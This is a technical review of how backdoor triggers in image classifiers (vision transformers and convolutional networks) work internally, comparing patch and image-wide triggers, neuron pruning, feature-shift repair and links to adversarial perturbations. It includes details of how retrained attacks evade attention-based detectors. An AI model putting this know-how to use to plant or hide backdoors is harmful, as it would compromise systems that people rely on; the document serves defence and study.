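Three of the four heads changed their output only when the trigger and the backdoor were both present, so the patch alone can't explain the change. The fourth was unaffected. These are only four of the model's 384 heads, and Hu and colleagues did not test an image-wide trigger, so their result doesn't show whether the two kinds of trigger affect heads differently. One head's labels changed from "armchair" and "candlestick" to "manhole" and "neck", but these are just the nearest labels on the list and probably not what the head detects.

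*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of trigger. It splits CLIP's final image vector into the contributions of individual image patches, attention heads and MLPs. Local patch attacks mainly changed the contributions of attention heads, while image-wide attacks mainly changed those of MLPs. The affected heads were concentrated in the last layer, and the affected MLPs were spread over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location, which fits the contrast between the two layer-23 heads that Hu and colleagues studied.

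This is good evidence that the two kinds of trigger change different components near the output, but weaker evidence about how the network detects them. A decomposition of the final vector attributes each contribution to the component that wrote it last, so if an attention head brings the signal to [CLS] and an MLP then converts it into the target class, much of the effect is attributed to the MLP. An MLP can't move information between tokens, so even an image-wide trigger's signal needs attention to get from the patches to [CLS].

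### Does attention to a trigger make the attack work?

Even a patch designed to attract attention needs backdoor training to link it to the target class. Yuan and colleagues optimized BadViT's patch to attract attention before they poisoned any training data. The clean DeiT and LeViT models assigned at most 0.02% of patched images to the target class, but after one epoch of backdoor training they assigned 100% of them to it.

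A trigger doesn't need to shift attention visibly either. The straddling square and the 4% Hello Kitty trigger each succeeded more than 90% of the time in DeiT-T while hardly changing the average attention map. Averaging over layers could hide strong shifts in a few heads, so this doesn't rule out a role for individual heads. But for image-wide triggers, the change in token content is enough to explain the success, even if attention stays the same. Attention depends on a token's content as well as its position, which may be why the patch trigger still worked in a vision transformer after Liu and colleagues moved it to neighbouring patches.

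The covering experiment shows that the highlighted region matters for patch triggers. But covering that region removes the trigger's pixels along with the attention they receive, and without those pixels the attack would fail regardless of what the attention heads did.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the attention patterns by retraining the attacks with a penalty on the detection scores. When only the consistency score was penalized, BadViT and BadCLIP still succeeded more than 99.8% of the time, but they could be detected by their entropy variance instead. These patch attacks therefore don't need all heads to converge on one spot. Penalizing both scores cut BadCLIP's success rate to 14.9% without harming its clean accuracy. BadViT kept its success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 40.7%. Penalizing only the entropy variance cut BadVision's success rate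 from 99% to 35%.

Huang and colleagues' results strongly link these patterns to backdoors in vision transformers, but calling them "unavoidable fingerprints", as they do, overstates the link. The detector flagged none of the retrained BadVision images, even though about a third of them still produced the attacker's caption. Some other triggers are designed to leave attention maps looking normal.

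A cleaner test would run a triggered image through the network while forcing every head to use the attention weights recorded for the clean version of the same image. This removes the first sum in the formula above and keeps the second. If the trigger works by redirecting attention, the attack should fail. The intervention should weaken patch triggers far more than triggers that put the same feature into every token.

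Subramanya and colleagues made a similar change to the architecture itself. They trained a ViT-Small from scratch with its attention layers replaced by layers that mix patches in the same fixed proportions for every image, so the network could not shift weight towards a trigger. The attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4% for BadNets, from 56.2% to 37.4% for the hidden square and from 27.4% to 20.4% for WaNet. WaNet lost about a quarter of its success, a relative loss between those of the two patch attacks. The new network was also less accurate on clean images (72.7% against 78.2%), so part of the drop may reflect a weaker model. Flexible attention seems to help both kinds of backdoor, but a patch trigger can still work more than half the time without it.

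## At what depth a trigger becomes a constant shift in convolutional networks

A convolutional network has no attention heads to carry a patch's signal from the corner of an image in one step. Instead, its filters pass the signal to neighbouring positions, layer by layer. If patches and image-wide triggers still behave differently inside such a network, attention can't be the reason. The first researchers to look for backdoors inside these networks examined individual neurons.

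### From backdoor neurons to a shift

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three attacks, whose triggers were a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for speech recognition and a Post-it note for traffic signs. In the last convolutional layer of the face network, some channels were almost inactive on clean images but active when the sunglasses appeared. They called these channels "backdoor neurons" and tried to remove them without knowing the trigger. They ranked the channels by average activity on clean images and deleted the least active first, stopping when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

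The attack's success rate dropped sharply only after Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had deleted 68 to 82% of the layer's channels. Many of those channels responded to neither clean nor backdoored inputs, so there could still have been few backdoor neurons. But they also built an attack that trains the clean and backdoor behaviour into the same channels, and pruning alone failed against it, so a backdoor doesn't need its own neurons.

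Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, assumed that a single neuron is enough to produce a backdoor's target class. Their scanner raises the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for any that push every image towards the same class. It detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most of their tests, which included patches, image-wide perturbations and photo filters. They warned that the assumption might fail for more advanced attacks. *FaceHack* (2020) reported such cases, in which triggers like a smile or a makeup filter made several neurons peak at once.

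Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that, in the attacks they studied, the backdoor raised the highest value in a channel's activation map more distinctly than it raised the map's overall magnitude. A small patch would be expected to do this, since it strongly affects a few positions and leaves the others unchanged.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured how much each channel responds to the trigger in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. Their measure, the trigger-activated change, is the average difference in a channel's activation with and without the trigger. The values for all the channels in a layer are the coordinates of the backdoor direction. If only a few neurons in the layer carry the backdoor, this direction has a few large coordinates and many close to zero.

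Later results fit that idea poorly. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues estimated the changes that triggers cause in the layer just before the final classifier of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and used the estimates to prune a fifth of the neurons. BadNets still succeeded on 38% of triggered images, TrojanNN on 70%, Blended on 44% and WaNet on 37%. Only Input-Aware fell below 1%. After they retrained the pruned network on clean images, BadNets returned to 100% and TrojanNN to 98%, while WaNet fell to 20%. Training on clean images can't create a backdoor, so the remaining neurons and earlier layers must have kept most of what the two patch attacks needed.

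*UNICORN* (2023) describes the backdoor as a particular projection value along a "compromised direction" in an intermediate layer. This direction can combine any number of neurons, so the description does not specify the depth at which it forms.

### The critical layer

Many detectors of triggered images examine the layer just before the fully connected ones, on the assumption that triggered images form a separate cluster there. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that Qi and colleagues built two attacks as counterexamples, one with a patch and one with a blended pattern. So neither kind of trigger has to produce a separate cluster.

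In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) showed that whether detection works can depend on the choice of layer. They trained MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and backdoored it with the BadNets attack. Their detector caught 1.3% of the triggered images when it used features from the usual layer and 99.99% when it used features from layers it selected itself.

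Jebreel and colleagues average the features of clean target-class images at each layer and measure how closely the features of other images point in the same direction. The features of clean target-class images and triggered images become less similar with depth, and the gap is widest at a "critical layer" in the second half of the network. The gap can then close as the trigger moves the features of its images towards those of the target class. In a ResNet-18 divided into ten layers, detection peaked at layer 8 for both the WaNet (98.1%) and Input-Aware (99.7%) attacks, but was only 0% and 2.4% at layer 10.

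This comparison doesn't isolate the trigger's effect. If the target class is "airplane", the method compares a triggered picture of a fox with clean pictures of airplanes. The network has begun to separate foxes from airplanes by the critical layer, so their representations would differ even without a trigger. The peak marks the depth at which the network represents what the picture shows but the trigger hasn't yet changed the class. That could be why the critical layer is in the second half of the network for all six attacks tested, whatever the trigger looks like.

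### One average shift at five depths

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues compared each image with its own triggered copy in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026). Their main network was PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. They backdoored it with seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10% and recorded its features at five depths. Depth 0 is the output of the first convolutional layer, and depths 1 to 4 are the outputs of the network's four blocks.

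At each depth, they averaged the shift that the trigger caused across 100 image pairs, subtracted this average from the features of triggered test images, and measured the recovered accuracy (RA). The shift has a separate value for every channel at every position in the feature map, so it corresponds to the all-token direction in a vision transformer.

Let $h(x_i)$ be the features of clean image $i$ at some depth, $b_i$ the shift that the trigger causes in this image, and $\bar b$ the average shift. After the subtraction, the features are

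$$h(x_i) + b_i - \bar b .$$

The only error left is the difference between each image's shift and the average shift. If the shift were the same for every image, the repair would be perfect. RA therefore measures how constant the shift is at that depth, counting only the variation that affects the rest of the network.

The table gives the results for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | RA, no repair | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
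|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blended | 93.6 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 75.6 | 55.1 | 38.9 |
| Blind | 80.2 | 0.4 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| BPP | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 66.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Input-Aware | 91.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

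For every attack, at least one depth brings RA within about 5 points of clean accuracy, but that depth ranges from the first layer to the last block. Ahlers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same network on GTSRB and with the deeper PreActResNet34 on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the RA for GTSRB, then for PreActResNet34.

| Attack | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
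|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.4 / 92.1 | 94.4 / 92.3 | 96.5 / 92.2 | 96.3 / 91.7 | 73.6 / 84.5 |
| Blended | 95.6 / 93.8 | 80.5 / 90.3 | 49.6 / 78.6 | 41.5 / 64.3 | 25.7 / 53.8 |
| FTrojan | 97.9 / 93.5 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 47.3 / 91.5 | 17.1 / 85.2 | 9.7 / 59.2 |
| Blind | – / 86.6 | – / 87.6 | – / 86.6 | – / 79.0 | – / 1.5 |
| BPP | 0.4 / 0.5 | 13.7 / 79.8 | 85.0 / 87.7 | 83.8 / 80.7 | 33.6 / 59.3 |
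| WaNet | 26.8 / 19.2 | 21.4 / 9.4 | 96.1 / 85.2 | 94.9 / 77.5 | 48.5 / 58.7 |
| Input-Aware | 6.5 / 3.8 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 10.4 / 5.7 | 56.9 / 65.8 | 84.1 / 88.5 |

The table omits Blind on GTSRB because that model failed to train properly. Its clean accuracy was 57%, and the attack succeeded only 53% of the time.

Triggers that repeat across images produce a constant shift from the start of the network, while triggers that vary produce one only in later layers. The shift of the BadNets patch lasts almost to the end of the network, but the shifts of Blended and FTrojan, which cover the whole image, usually become less constant much earlier. Repetition thus seems to determine how early a constant shift appears, and the trigger's area seems to determine how long it lasts. This inference from the tables is more specific than the conclusion of Ahlers and colleagues, who write that the best depth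 depends mainly on the attack and that more complex triggers need deeper layers.

### When a constant shift appears

The depth 0 results follow almost entirely from the pixels. Like the patch embedding of a vision transformer, the first convolutional layer is linear, so the repair amounts to subtracting the average pixel change from the image. With $q$ for the pasted pattern, $k$ for the blended picture, $\alpha$ for the blend ratio and $\bar x$ for the average image, the repair gives

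$$q-(q-\bar x)=\bar x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha k+(1-\alpha)x-\alpha(k-\bar x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\bar x .$$

The first result applies inside a pasted patch. The repair covers the trigger with a small piece of the average image, which still hides a corner of the picture but no longer activates the backdoor. The second result applies to Blended. The Hello Kitty image disappears completely, leaving the original picture with slightly less contrast (80% of the original at $\alpha = 0.2$). A warp's average pixel change is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the trigger in place.

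FTrojan's RA at depth 0 is within 0.2 points of clean accuracy in all three networks. This strongly suggests that the attack as used here adds the same ripple to every image instead of overwriting the original frequencies.

For BPP, WaNet and Input-Aware, the subtraction works only after the network has converted pixel changes that differ between images into features that change in the same way every time. On CIFAR-10, it begins to work at depth 1 for BPP, depth 2 for WaNet and depth 4 for Input-Aware. On GTSRB, BPP and WaNet both need depth 2, and Input-Aware again needs a greater depth.

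One plausible reason is that the network needs a larger part of the image to recognize some triggers than others. In the standard layout of PreActResNet18, a unit depends on a window 11 pixels wide at depth 1 and 25 pixels wide at depth 2. By depth 3, the window is larger than the 32-pixel image. Rounded colours can show up within a few neighbouring pixels. WaNet's control points are about 10 pixels apart, so a unit needs a larger window to distinguish the trigger's warp from the random warps used in training. Input-Aware's pattern has to match the content of the image, so the network must process that content first.

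Steering all tokens in vision transformers gave a similar result. It worked from the earliest layers for fixed triggers, but only from a few layers in for WaNet. This difference in depth therefore doesn't depend on attention.

Ahlers and colleagues found that BadNets and Blended are easiest to repair early in the network, and they contrast this with the critical layer, which is in the second half. The two findings are compatible because the critical layer is where triggered images look least like the target class, while repair works best where the trigger changes every image in the same way.

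### Why the shift becomes less constant

For both BadNets and Blended, the average captures the initial shift almost perfectly. By depth 3, RA on CIFAR-10 is still 91% for BadNets but only 68% for Blended. A likely mechanism is the non-linear step in each layer, which mixes the trigger with the image content.

The usual non-linear step, ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a blended pattern adds 3 to a unit's input in every image. Without the pattern, the input is −4 in image A, −1 in image B and 2 in image C, so the unit outputs 0, 0 and 2. With the pattern, the inputs are −1, 2 and 5, and the outputs are 0, 2 and 5. The shift was 3 in every image before ReLU, but afterwards it is 0 in A, 2 in B and 3 in C, an average of 1.67. Subtracting this average from the outputs with the pattern gives −1.67, 0.33 and 3.33 instead of the clean values of 0, 0 and 2. A pattern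 that covers the whole image causes errors like this at every position, and later layers add more.

Units whose receptive fields contain only the patch produce the same output in every triggered image. Subtracting the average shift sets them to their average clean output, which is wrong for any particular picture, but the error is limited to positions the patch can affect. For a 3 × 3 square in the corner, the standard layout of PreActResNet18 gives these upper limits on the affected positions.

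| Depth | Size of feature map | Region the patch can reach | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 8 × 8 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 7 × 7 | 19% |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 7 × 7 | 77% |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 | 100% |

The effect is usually weaker near the edge of the region, so 77% is probably an overestimate of the patch's real influence at depth 3. The limits fit the BadNets results, where RA barely changes through depth 3 and then drops at depth 4.

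BPP and WaNet also cover the whole image, and their shifts become less constant with depth, as expected, but later than those of Blended and FTrojan. Between depths 2 and 4 on CIFAR-10, RA falls by 19 points for BPP and 30 for WaNet, compared with 13 for BadNets. Nearly all of the loss for BPP and WaNet comes in the last block. From depth 2 to depth 3, they lose only 1 or 2 points, while Blended loses 11 and FTrojan 21.

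WaNet's training procedure may help make its trigger a constant shift. Its noise mode trains the network to classify randomly warped pictures correctly, so the features that represent the object may hardly respond to warping. The trigger would then mainly change the features that detect it, and those are easy to subtract. Training a WaNet model without the noise mode would test this.

The network and dataset also matter. At depth 3, FTrojan's RA is 85% in PreActResNet34 but 55% in PreActResNet18 on the same dataset, and 17% on GTSRB. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the spread could be due to chance.

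The Blind attack is harder to reconcile with the idea that a trigger's area determines how well its shift survives. Blind plants the backdoor by changing how the training code computes its loss, and its best-known triggers are small, fixed pixel patterns. Subtraction works from depth 0, as expected for a fixed trigger, and RA is steady through depth 2. At depth 4, RA falls to 4.3% in PreActResNet18 and 1.5% in PreActResNet34, far below its value for any image-wide attack in the same networks. If these models also used a small pattern as the trigger, confining it to a small area did not preserve its shift.

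Loss of the true class's features could also explain the collapse, and may limit subtraction in the late layers of vision transformers too. With ten classes, subtracting the average shift would restore only about 1/9 of the "fox" feature that a triggered fox image had lost. With the 43 classes of GTSRB, it would restore about 1/42. Consistent with this, all six attacks that trained properly in PreActResNet18 have a lower RA at depth 4 on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. But having more classes could also make any leftover error more likely to change the predicted class.

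Ahlers and colleagues similarly suggest that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a stable shift, before later layers discard the picture's content. For the Input-Aware trigger on CIFAR-10, subtraction at depth 4 still recovers 88% of the images, so this loss isn't inevitable by that depth. The network may detect this trigger so late that the features of the true class are still present.

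The shifts for individual images would help distinguish the two mechanisms. If the trigger shifts all fox images in one way and all frog images in another, the lost class features are responsible. If the shifts also vary widely among fox images, the cause is more likely that the trigger mixes with each image's content.

The link between repetition and early repair is much better supported than the link between area and survival. At depth 0, every fixed trigger in a properly trained model reaches at least 74% RA, and no input-dependent trigger exceeds 27%, although most of this gap follows from averaging pixels. The evidence for the second link comes only from BadNets, the one attack in the tables that is clearly both local and fixed.

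### Repair without knowing the trigger

Ahlers and colleagues also built a defence that works without image pairs. It takes images that another detector has flagged and estimates the shift in two ways. The first is the difference between the average features of the flagged images and those of 100 clean images. The second is the average difference between the flagged images and blurred, recoloured copies of them. This assumes that blurring damages the trigger more than the object. The defence averages the two estimates, tries each depth in order and keeps the first result that changes the predicted class.

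On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, the tenth flagged image received its true label 86% of the time for BadNets, 64% for Blended, 68% for FTrojan, 78% for BPP, 71% for WaNet and 72% for Input-Aware. Images with the BadNets patch were corrected most often, and images with input-dependent triggers were corrected more often than those with fixed image-wide triggers. This order differs from the one at depth 0 with pairs, so much of the error here probably comes from estimating the shift or choosing the depth.

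A variant replaces subtraction with projection, which measures how far each image's features extend along the estimated direction and resets that amount to the clean average. For example, if the trigger moves one image by 2 and another by 4 in that direction, subtracting the average of 3 leaves errors of −1 and +1. Projection removes both errors, but it also erases any difference between the images in that direction that the trigger didn't cause. Projection improved accuracy for BadNets, Blended and FTrojan but could reduce it for WaNet and Input-Aware. So for fixed triggers, some of the variation may be in the size of the shift more than in its direction.

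### A second estimate in the last layer

Iwahana and colleagues estimated the shift from the opposite side, using only clean images. Let $\hat x_i$ be the features of image $i$ just before the final linear layer and $w_k$ that layer's weights for class $k$. For each class, they computed the shortest shift $s_k$ that moves every clean reference image into it:

$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all images } i \text{ and classes } j\neq k .$$

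If three images fall short of class $k$ by 3, 4 and 5 points, the shift must add 5 points, so the largest shortfall determines its length. Iwahana and colleagues expected the shift to be unusually short for a backdoor's target class, because training on poisoned data moves that class's boundary towards the clean images.

The table shows how many standard deviations the length of the shortest shift lies below the mean across classes. In every backdoored network, the shortest shift belonged to the target class. LIRA is an attack with a learned, nearly invisible trigger.

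| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.48 | 1.52 | 2.45 |
| BadNets | 2.35 | 2.77 | 6.39 |
| TrojanNN | 2.50 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| Blended | 2.60 | 2.99 | 5.36 |
| WaNet | 2.91 | 3.88 | 6.43 |
| Input-Aware | 2.92 | 4.65 | 6.85 |
| LIRA | 2.62 | 2.86 | 4.18 |

With ten classes, no value can lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and the CIFAR-10 scores are crowded close to that limit. The attacks are easier to compare on the other two datasets. On both, Input-Aware and WaNet give the most extreme values, although BadNets nearly matches WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. The attacker's control over training doesn't explain this, because LIRA's attacker also controls training and LIRA scores much lower. The scores for patch and image-wide triggers don't form separate groups.

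If there are fewer classes than features and the class weights are sufficiently independent, the calculation finds such a shift for every class, even in a clean network, so finding one proves little. The better evidence is that the target-class shift closely tracks the actual changes the trigger causes, neuron by neuron. When Iwahana and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks to keep the correct label even after this shift, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The highest remaining attack success rate was 10.9%, for BadNets.

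Near the output, a single shift can therefore replace a trigger of either kind, even though subtracting the average shift at depth 4 often fails to restore the true class. To send an image into the target class, the shift only has to be large enough to cross that class's boundary, so some variation between images does no harm. To restore the true class of a triggered fox image, the subtraction must also leave "fox" ahead of the eight other wrong classes, which requires features that the trigger may already have suppressed.

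## Whether adversarial perturbations use the same internal direction

Artificially shifting the features near the output of a convolutional network can have the same effect as a trigger. Adversarial examples might produce a similar shift by changing the pixels. They are images with tiny changes that make the network give a wrong answer, and a search with access to the network finds these changes. If the search often ends at the backdoor's target class and changes the activations in the same way as the trigger, the backdoor can be activated without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues found that this happens in vision transformers with some faint triggers, but hardly at all with patches.

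### PGD and the cosine test

PGD, the search that helped to show when each trigger's signal reaches [CLS], starts from an image with label $y$. It changes every colour value in small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error $L$ on that label:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^k+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(f(x^k),y)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved too far from the original. With a limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a colour value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts as a success. Targeted PGD instead lowers the error on one chosen class.

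Karayalçin and colleagues ran untargeted PGD with this limit, using 5 steps from clean images and 15 from triggered ones. As before, the measure at each layer is the cosine between the change $v$ in [CLS] and the backdoor direction $r$:

$$\cos(v,r)=\frac{v\cdot r}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

A change of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 with the direction (3, 4), and a change of (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. The square of the cosine is the share of the change's squared length that lies along the direction, so a cosine of 0.80 means 64% and a cosine of 0.05 means 0.25%.

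The cosine ignores the size of a change, so (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 1 with the trigger's shift even though it is a tenth as long and might be far too small to activate the backdoor. Zero is also not always the right baseline, because PGD can push [CLS] away from a trigger's direction even on clean images, as it did with SSBA. It is safer to compare the cosines for images that reach the target class with those for images that reach other classes.

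### Starting from clean images

The table shows results for the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning. The second column is the number of clean images, out of 3,200, that PGD moved into the target class. The next four columns give the average cosine for those images at different layers, and the last column gives the average for all other images.

| Attack | Images reaching target | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Other images, layer 6 |
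|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 243 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Blended | 7 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| WaNet | 128 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| SSBA | 2 | −0.27 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.31 |
| Input-Aware | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0.00 |

For WaNet and BPP, the cosine similarity jumps at layer 6, but only for images that the network classifies as the target class. For BadNets, the similarity for these images stays as low as for other images until the last few layers. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of this late rise to the prediction itself, since by then [CLS] has begun to represent the class that the network will output.

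However, layer 6 is a poor place to compare these attacks because the BadNets signal reaches [CLS] late. At that layer, the backdoor direction contains little of the trigger for a perturbation to align with. It is fairer to compare them at a layer the signal has reached. In the models with 5% poisoning, PGD also returned some triggered images to their true class, and the cosines at layer 9 were as follows.

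| Attack | Clean images that reach the target class | Triggered images that return to their true class |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.05 | −0.64 |
| WaNet | 0.67 | −0.74 |
| BPP | 0.80 | −0.80 |

At layer 9, [CLS] clearly carries the BadNets signal, because PGD reverses it. But PGD hardly moves [CLS] along this direction when it pushes clean images into the target class. For WaNet and BPP, PGD moves [CLS] along the trigger direction on clean images and against it on triggered images. The contrast between BadNets and these two faint triggers therefore still holds in the fairer comparison.

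Karayalçin and colleagues explain the contrast by the limit on pixel changes. BPP's rounding, before dithering, stays well within that limit, so PGD can produce something very close to BPP's trigger, but it cannot produce a bright patch. WaNet is less clear because its warp can change pixels at sharp edges by much more than 8 steps, and PGD can reproduce its trigger only partly. That partial match is consistent with WaNet's much lower count than BPP's.

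The limit doesn't explain the results for SSBA, whose noise is faint. On CIFAR-100, SSBA works about 98% of the time, but PGD moved only two images into the target class. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, PGD moved 2,224 of 3,200 images into the target class, with an average cosine of 0.81 at layer 6. It moved 123 with 5% poisoning and 124 with 1%, with average cosines of 0.30 and −0.07. The strength of the backdoor can't explain the drop between 10% and 5%, because the trigger succeeded about 99% of the time in both models. Chance differences between single training runs may explain it.

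WaNet's alignment also varies between datasets. At layer 6 it was 0.63 on Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, close to the CIFAR-100 value. On CIFAR-10, PGD moved 1,203 images into WaNet's target class, more than for any other attack at that poisoning rate, but their average cosine was only 0.23 at both layer 8 and layer 11. The layer 11 value was the lowest of the six attacks, compared with 0.35 for BadNets and 0.43 for TrojanNN. The standard deviation at layer 8 was 0.51, so some perturbations followed the direction closely while others moved against it.

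The CIFAR-10 result limits what we can conclude from the high cosines on the other datasets. PGD can send more than a third of the images to the target class without moving most of them along the backdoor direction, so a large number of images reaching that class is weak evidence that PGD uses the backdoor. It is also too general to say that PGD aligns with the backdoor direction for faint triggers but not for patches. BPP is the only faint trigger with clear alignment on both datasets where Karayalçin and colleagues tested it, but its alignment on CIFAR-10 falls to 0.24 at layer 8 when the poisoning rate is 1%.

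### Starting from triggered images

A network with a working backdoor assigns a triggered image to the target class, so untargeted PGD pushes the image out of that class. Karayalçin and colleagues report that this returned 20 to 50% of triggered CIFAR-100 images to their true class. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the share ranged from 30% for TrojanNN to 71% for SSBA. On Tiny ImageNet it was only 5 to 16%, but if the images had spread evenly over the other classes, only about 0.5% would have landed in their true class.

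The TrojanNN shares on CIFAR-100 are unreliable because the summary table gives 35% to 48%, but the image counts in the appendix correspond to 5% to 11%. For the other attacks, the two sets of figures agree to within about a percentage point.

In the last layers, the perturbation points strongly against the backdoor direction for every attack. At layer 11 in the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoning, the average cosine for images that return to their true class ranges from −0.66 for TrojanNN to −0.93 for SSBA. Images that end up in another wrong class have nearly the same averages (−0.92 for both groups with Blended), except with TrojanNN, where their average is −0.19.

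These late values are weaker evidence than they seem, because the late-layer direction probably includes the target class's own feature. PGD can move an image out of the target class only by making another class score higher, so it would have to move against that feature whether or not the original trigger was involved. The middle layers, where the cosines showed the order in which the triggers reached [CLS], are better evidence.

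Yin, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, had found something similar in a convolutional network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six backdoor attacks and ran PGD on clean and triggered images. Triggered images needed more steps before the prediction changed, and for every attack at least 40% of them then received their true label. Averaged over five attacks, a defence that combined the number of steps with the size of the gradient detected 98.35% of the poisoned training images and wrongly flagged 1.35% of the clean ones.

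TrojanNN, WaNet and Input-Aware needed more steps than BadNets and Blended, so the extra steps did not separate patch triggers from image-wide ones. Yin and colleagues think that stronger attacks take longer to undo because they associate the trigger more strongly with the target class.

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that PGD needs the extra steps to reverse the backdoor feature inside the network. Their cosines are consistent with this, but they compared activations only at the end of the search. The target class may instead start with a larger lead on triggered images, and any large lead takes more steps to overcome. Recording the cosine after each step, and comparing triggered images with clean ones that the network classifies just as confidently, would distinguish the two explanations.

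### Does PGD favour the target class?

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that backdoored networks strongly tended to classify adversarially perturbed clean images as the backdoor's target class. In the main example, the researchers applied an untargeted attack to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a backdoored network assigned more than 40% of the results to the target class. A network without a backdoor spread them almost evenly over the wrong classes. When the researchers chose a different target class for the backdoor, the perturbed images tended to be classified as that class instead. The work extends an earlier defence from *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2023).

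*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), however, found that the target class was among the least common results of untargeted PGD in its own backdoored networks. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of the images ended up in that class.

In the table, "even share" is the percentage of images that would reach the target class if every image changed class and they spread evenly over the wrong classes. The results for vision transformers are from models with 10% poisoning.

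| Study | Network | Classes | Even share | Share reaching the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Variant of ResNet-18 | 10 | 11% | Over 40% in the main example |
| Abad and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 | 11% | 1% for WaNet |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 10 | 11% | 16% (SSBA) to 38% (WaNet) |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 100 | 1% | 0% (Input-Aware) to 41% (BPP) |
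| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 200 | 0.5% | 3% (TrojanNN) to 70% (SSBA) |

Yin and colleagues started from triggered images and found that many return to their true class. This could happen whether or not adversarial perturbations use the same internal direction as the trigger, so their results do not belong in this comparison.

Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the preference is largely confined to datasets with few classes. This is partly because the even share shrinks as the number of classes grows. For BadNets, the share falls from 20% on CIFAR-10 to 8% on CIFAR-100, but 20% is less than twice the even share, while 8% is more than seven times it. Niu and colleagues also found the preference on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, and the two largest shares in the larger ViT datasets are 41% and 70%. More classes give PGD more wrong classes to reach, but the trigger and the individual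 network clearly matter too.

An even split across classes is a doubtful baseline for the transformers. In the BadNets and WaNet models for CIFAR-100, some other classes each received about as many images as the target class. Some classes may receive more adversarial examples than others even in a network without a backdoor, but Karayalçin and colleagues report no PGD results for a transformer of that kind.

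The findings of Niu and colleagues conflict with those of Abad and colleagues, even though both groups used ResNet-18-family networks on CIFAR-10 and shared several triggers, so neither the number of classes nor the architecture explains the conflict. Their networks did differ in quality. Those of Niu and colleagues had clean accuracies of 94 to 95%, and WaNet succeeded 99.5% of the time. Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, reaching a clean accuracy of 78.9% and a WaNet success rate of 60.3%. Weak backdoors can't fully explain the conflict, because BadNets still succeeded 97.3% of the time in the networks of Abad and colleagues.

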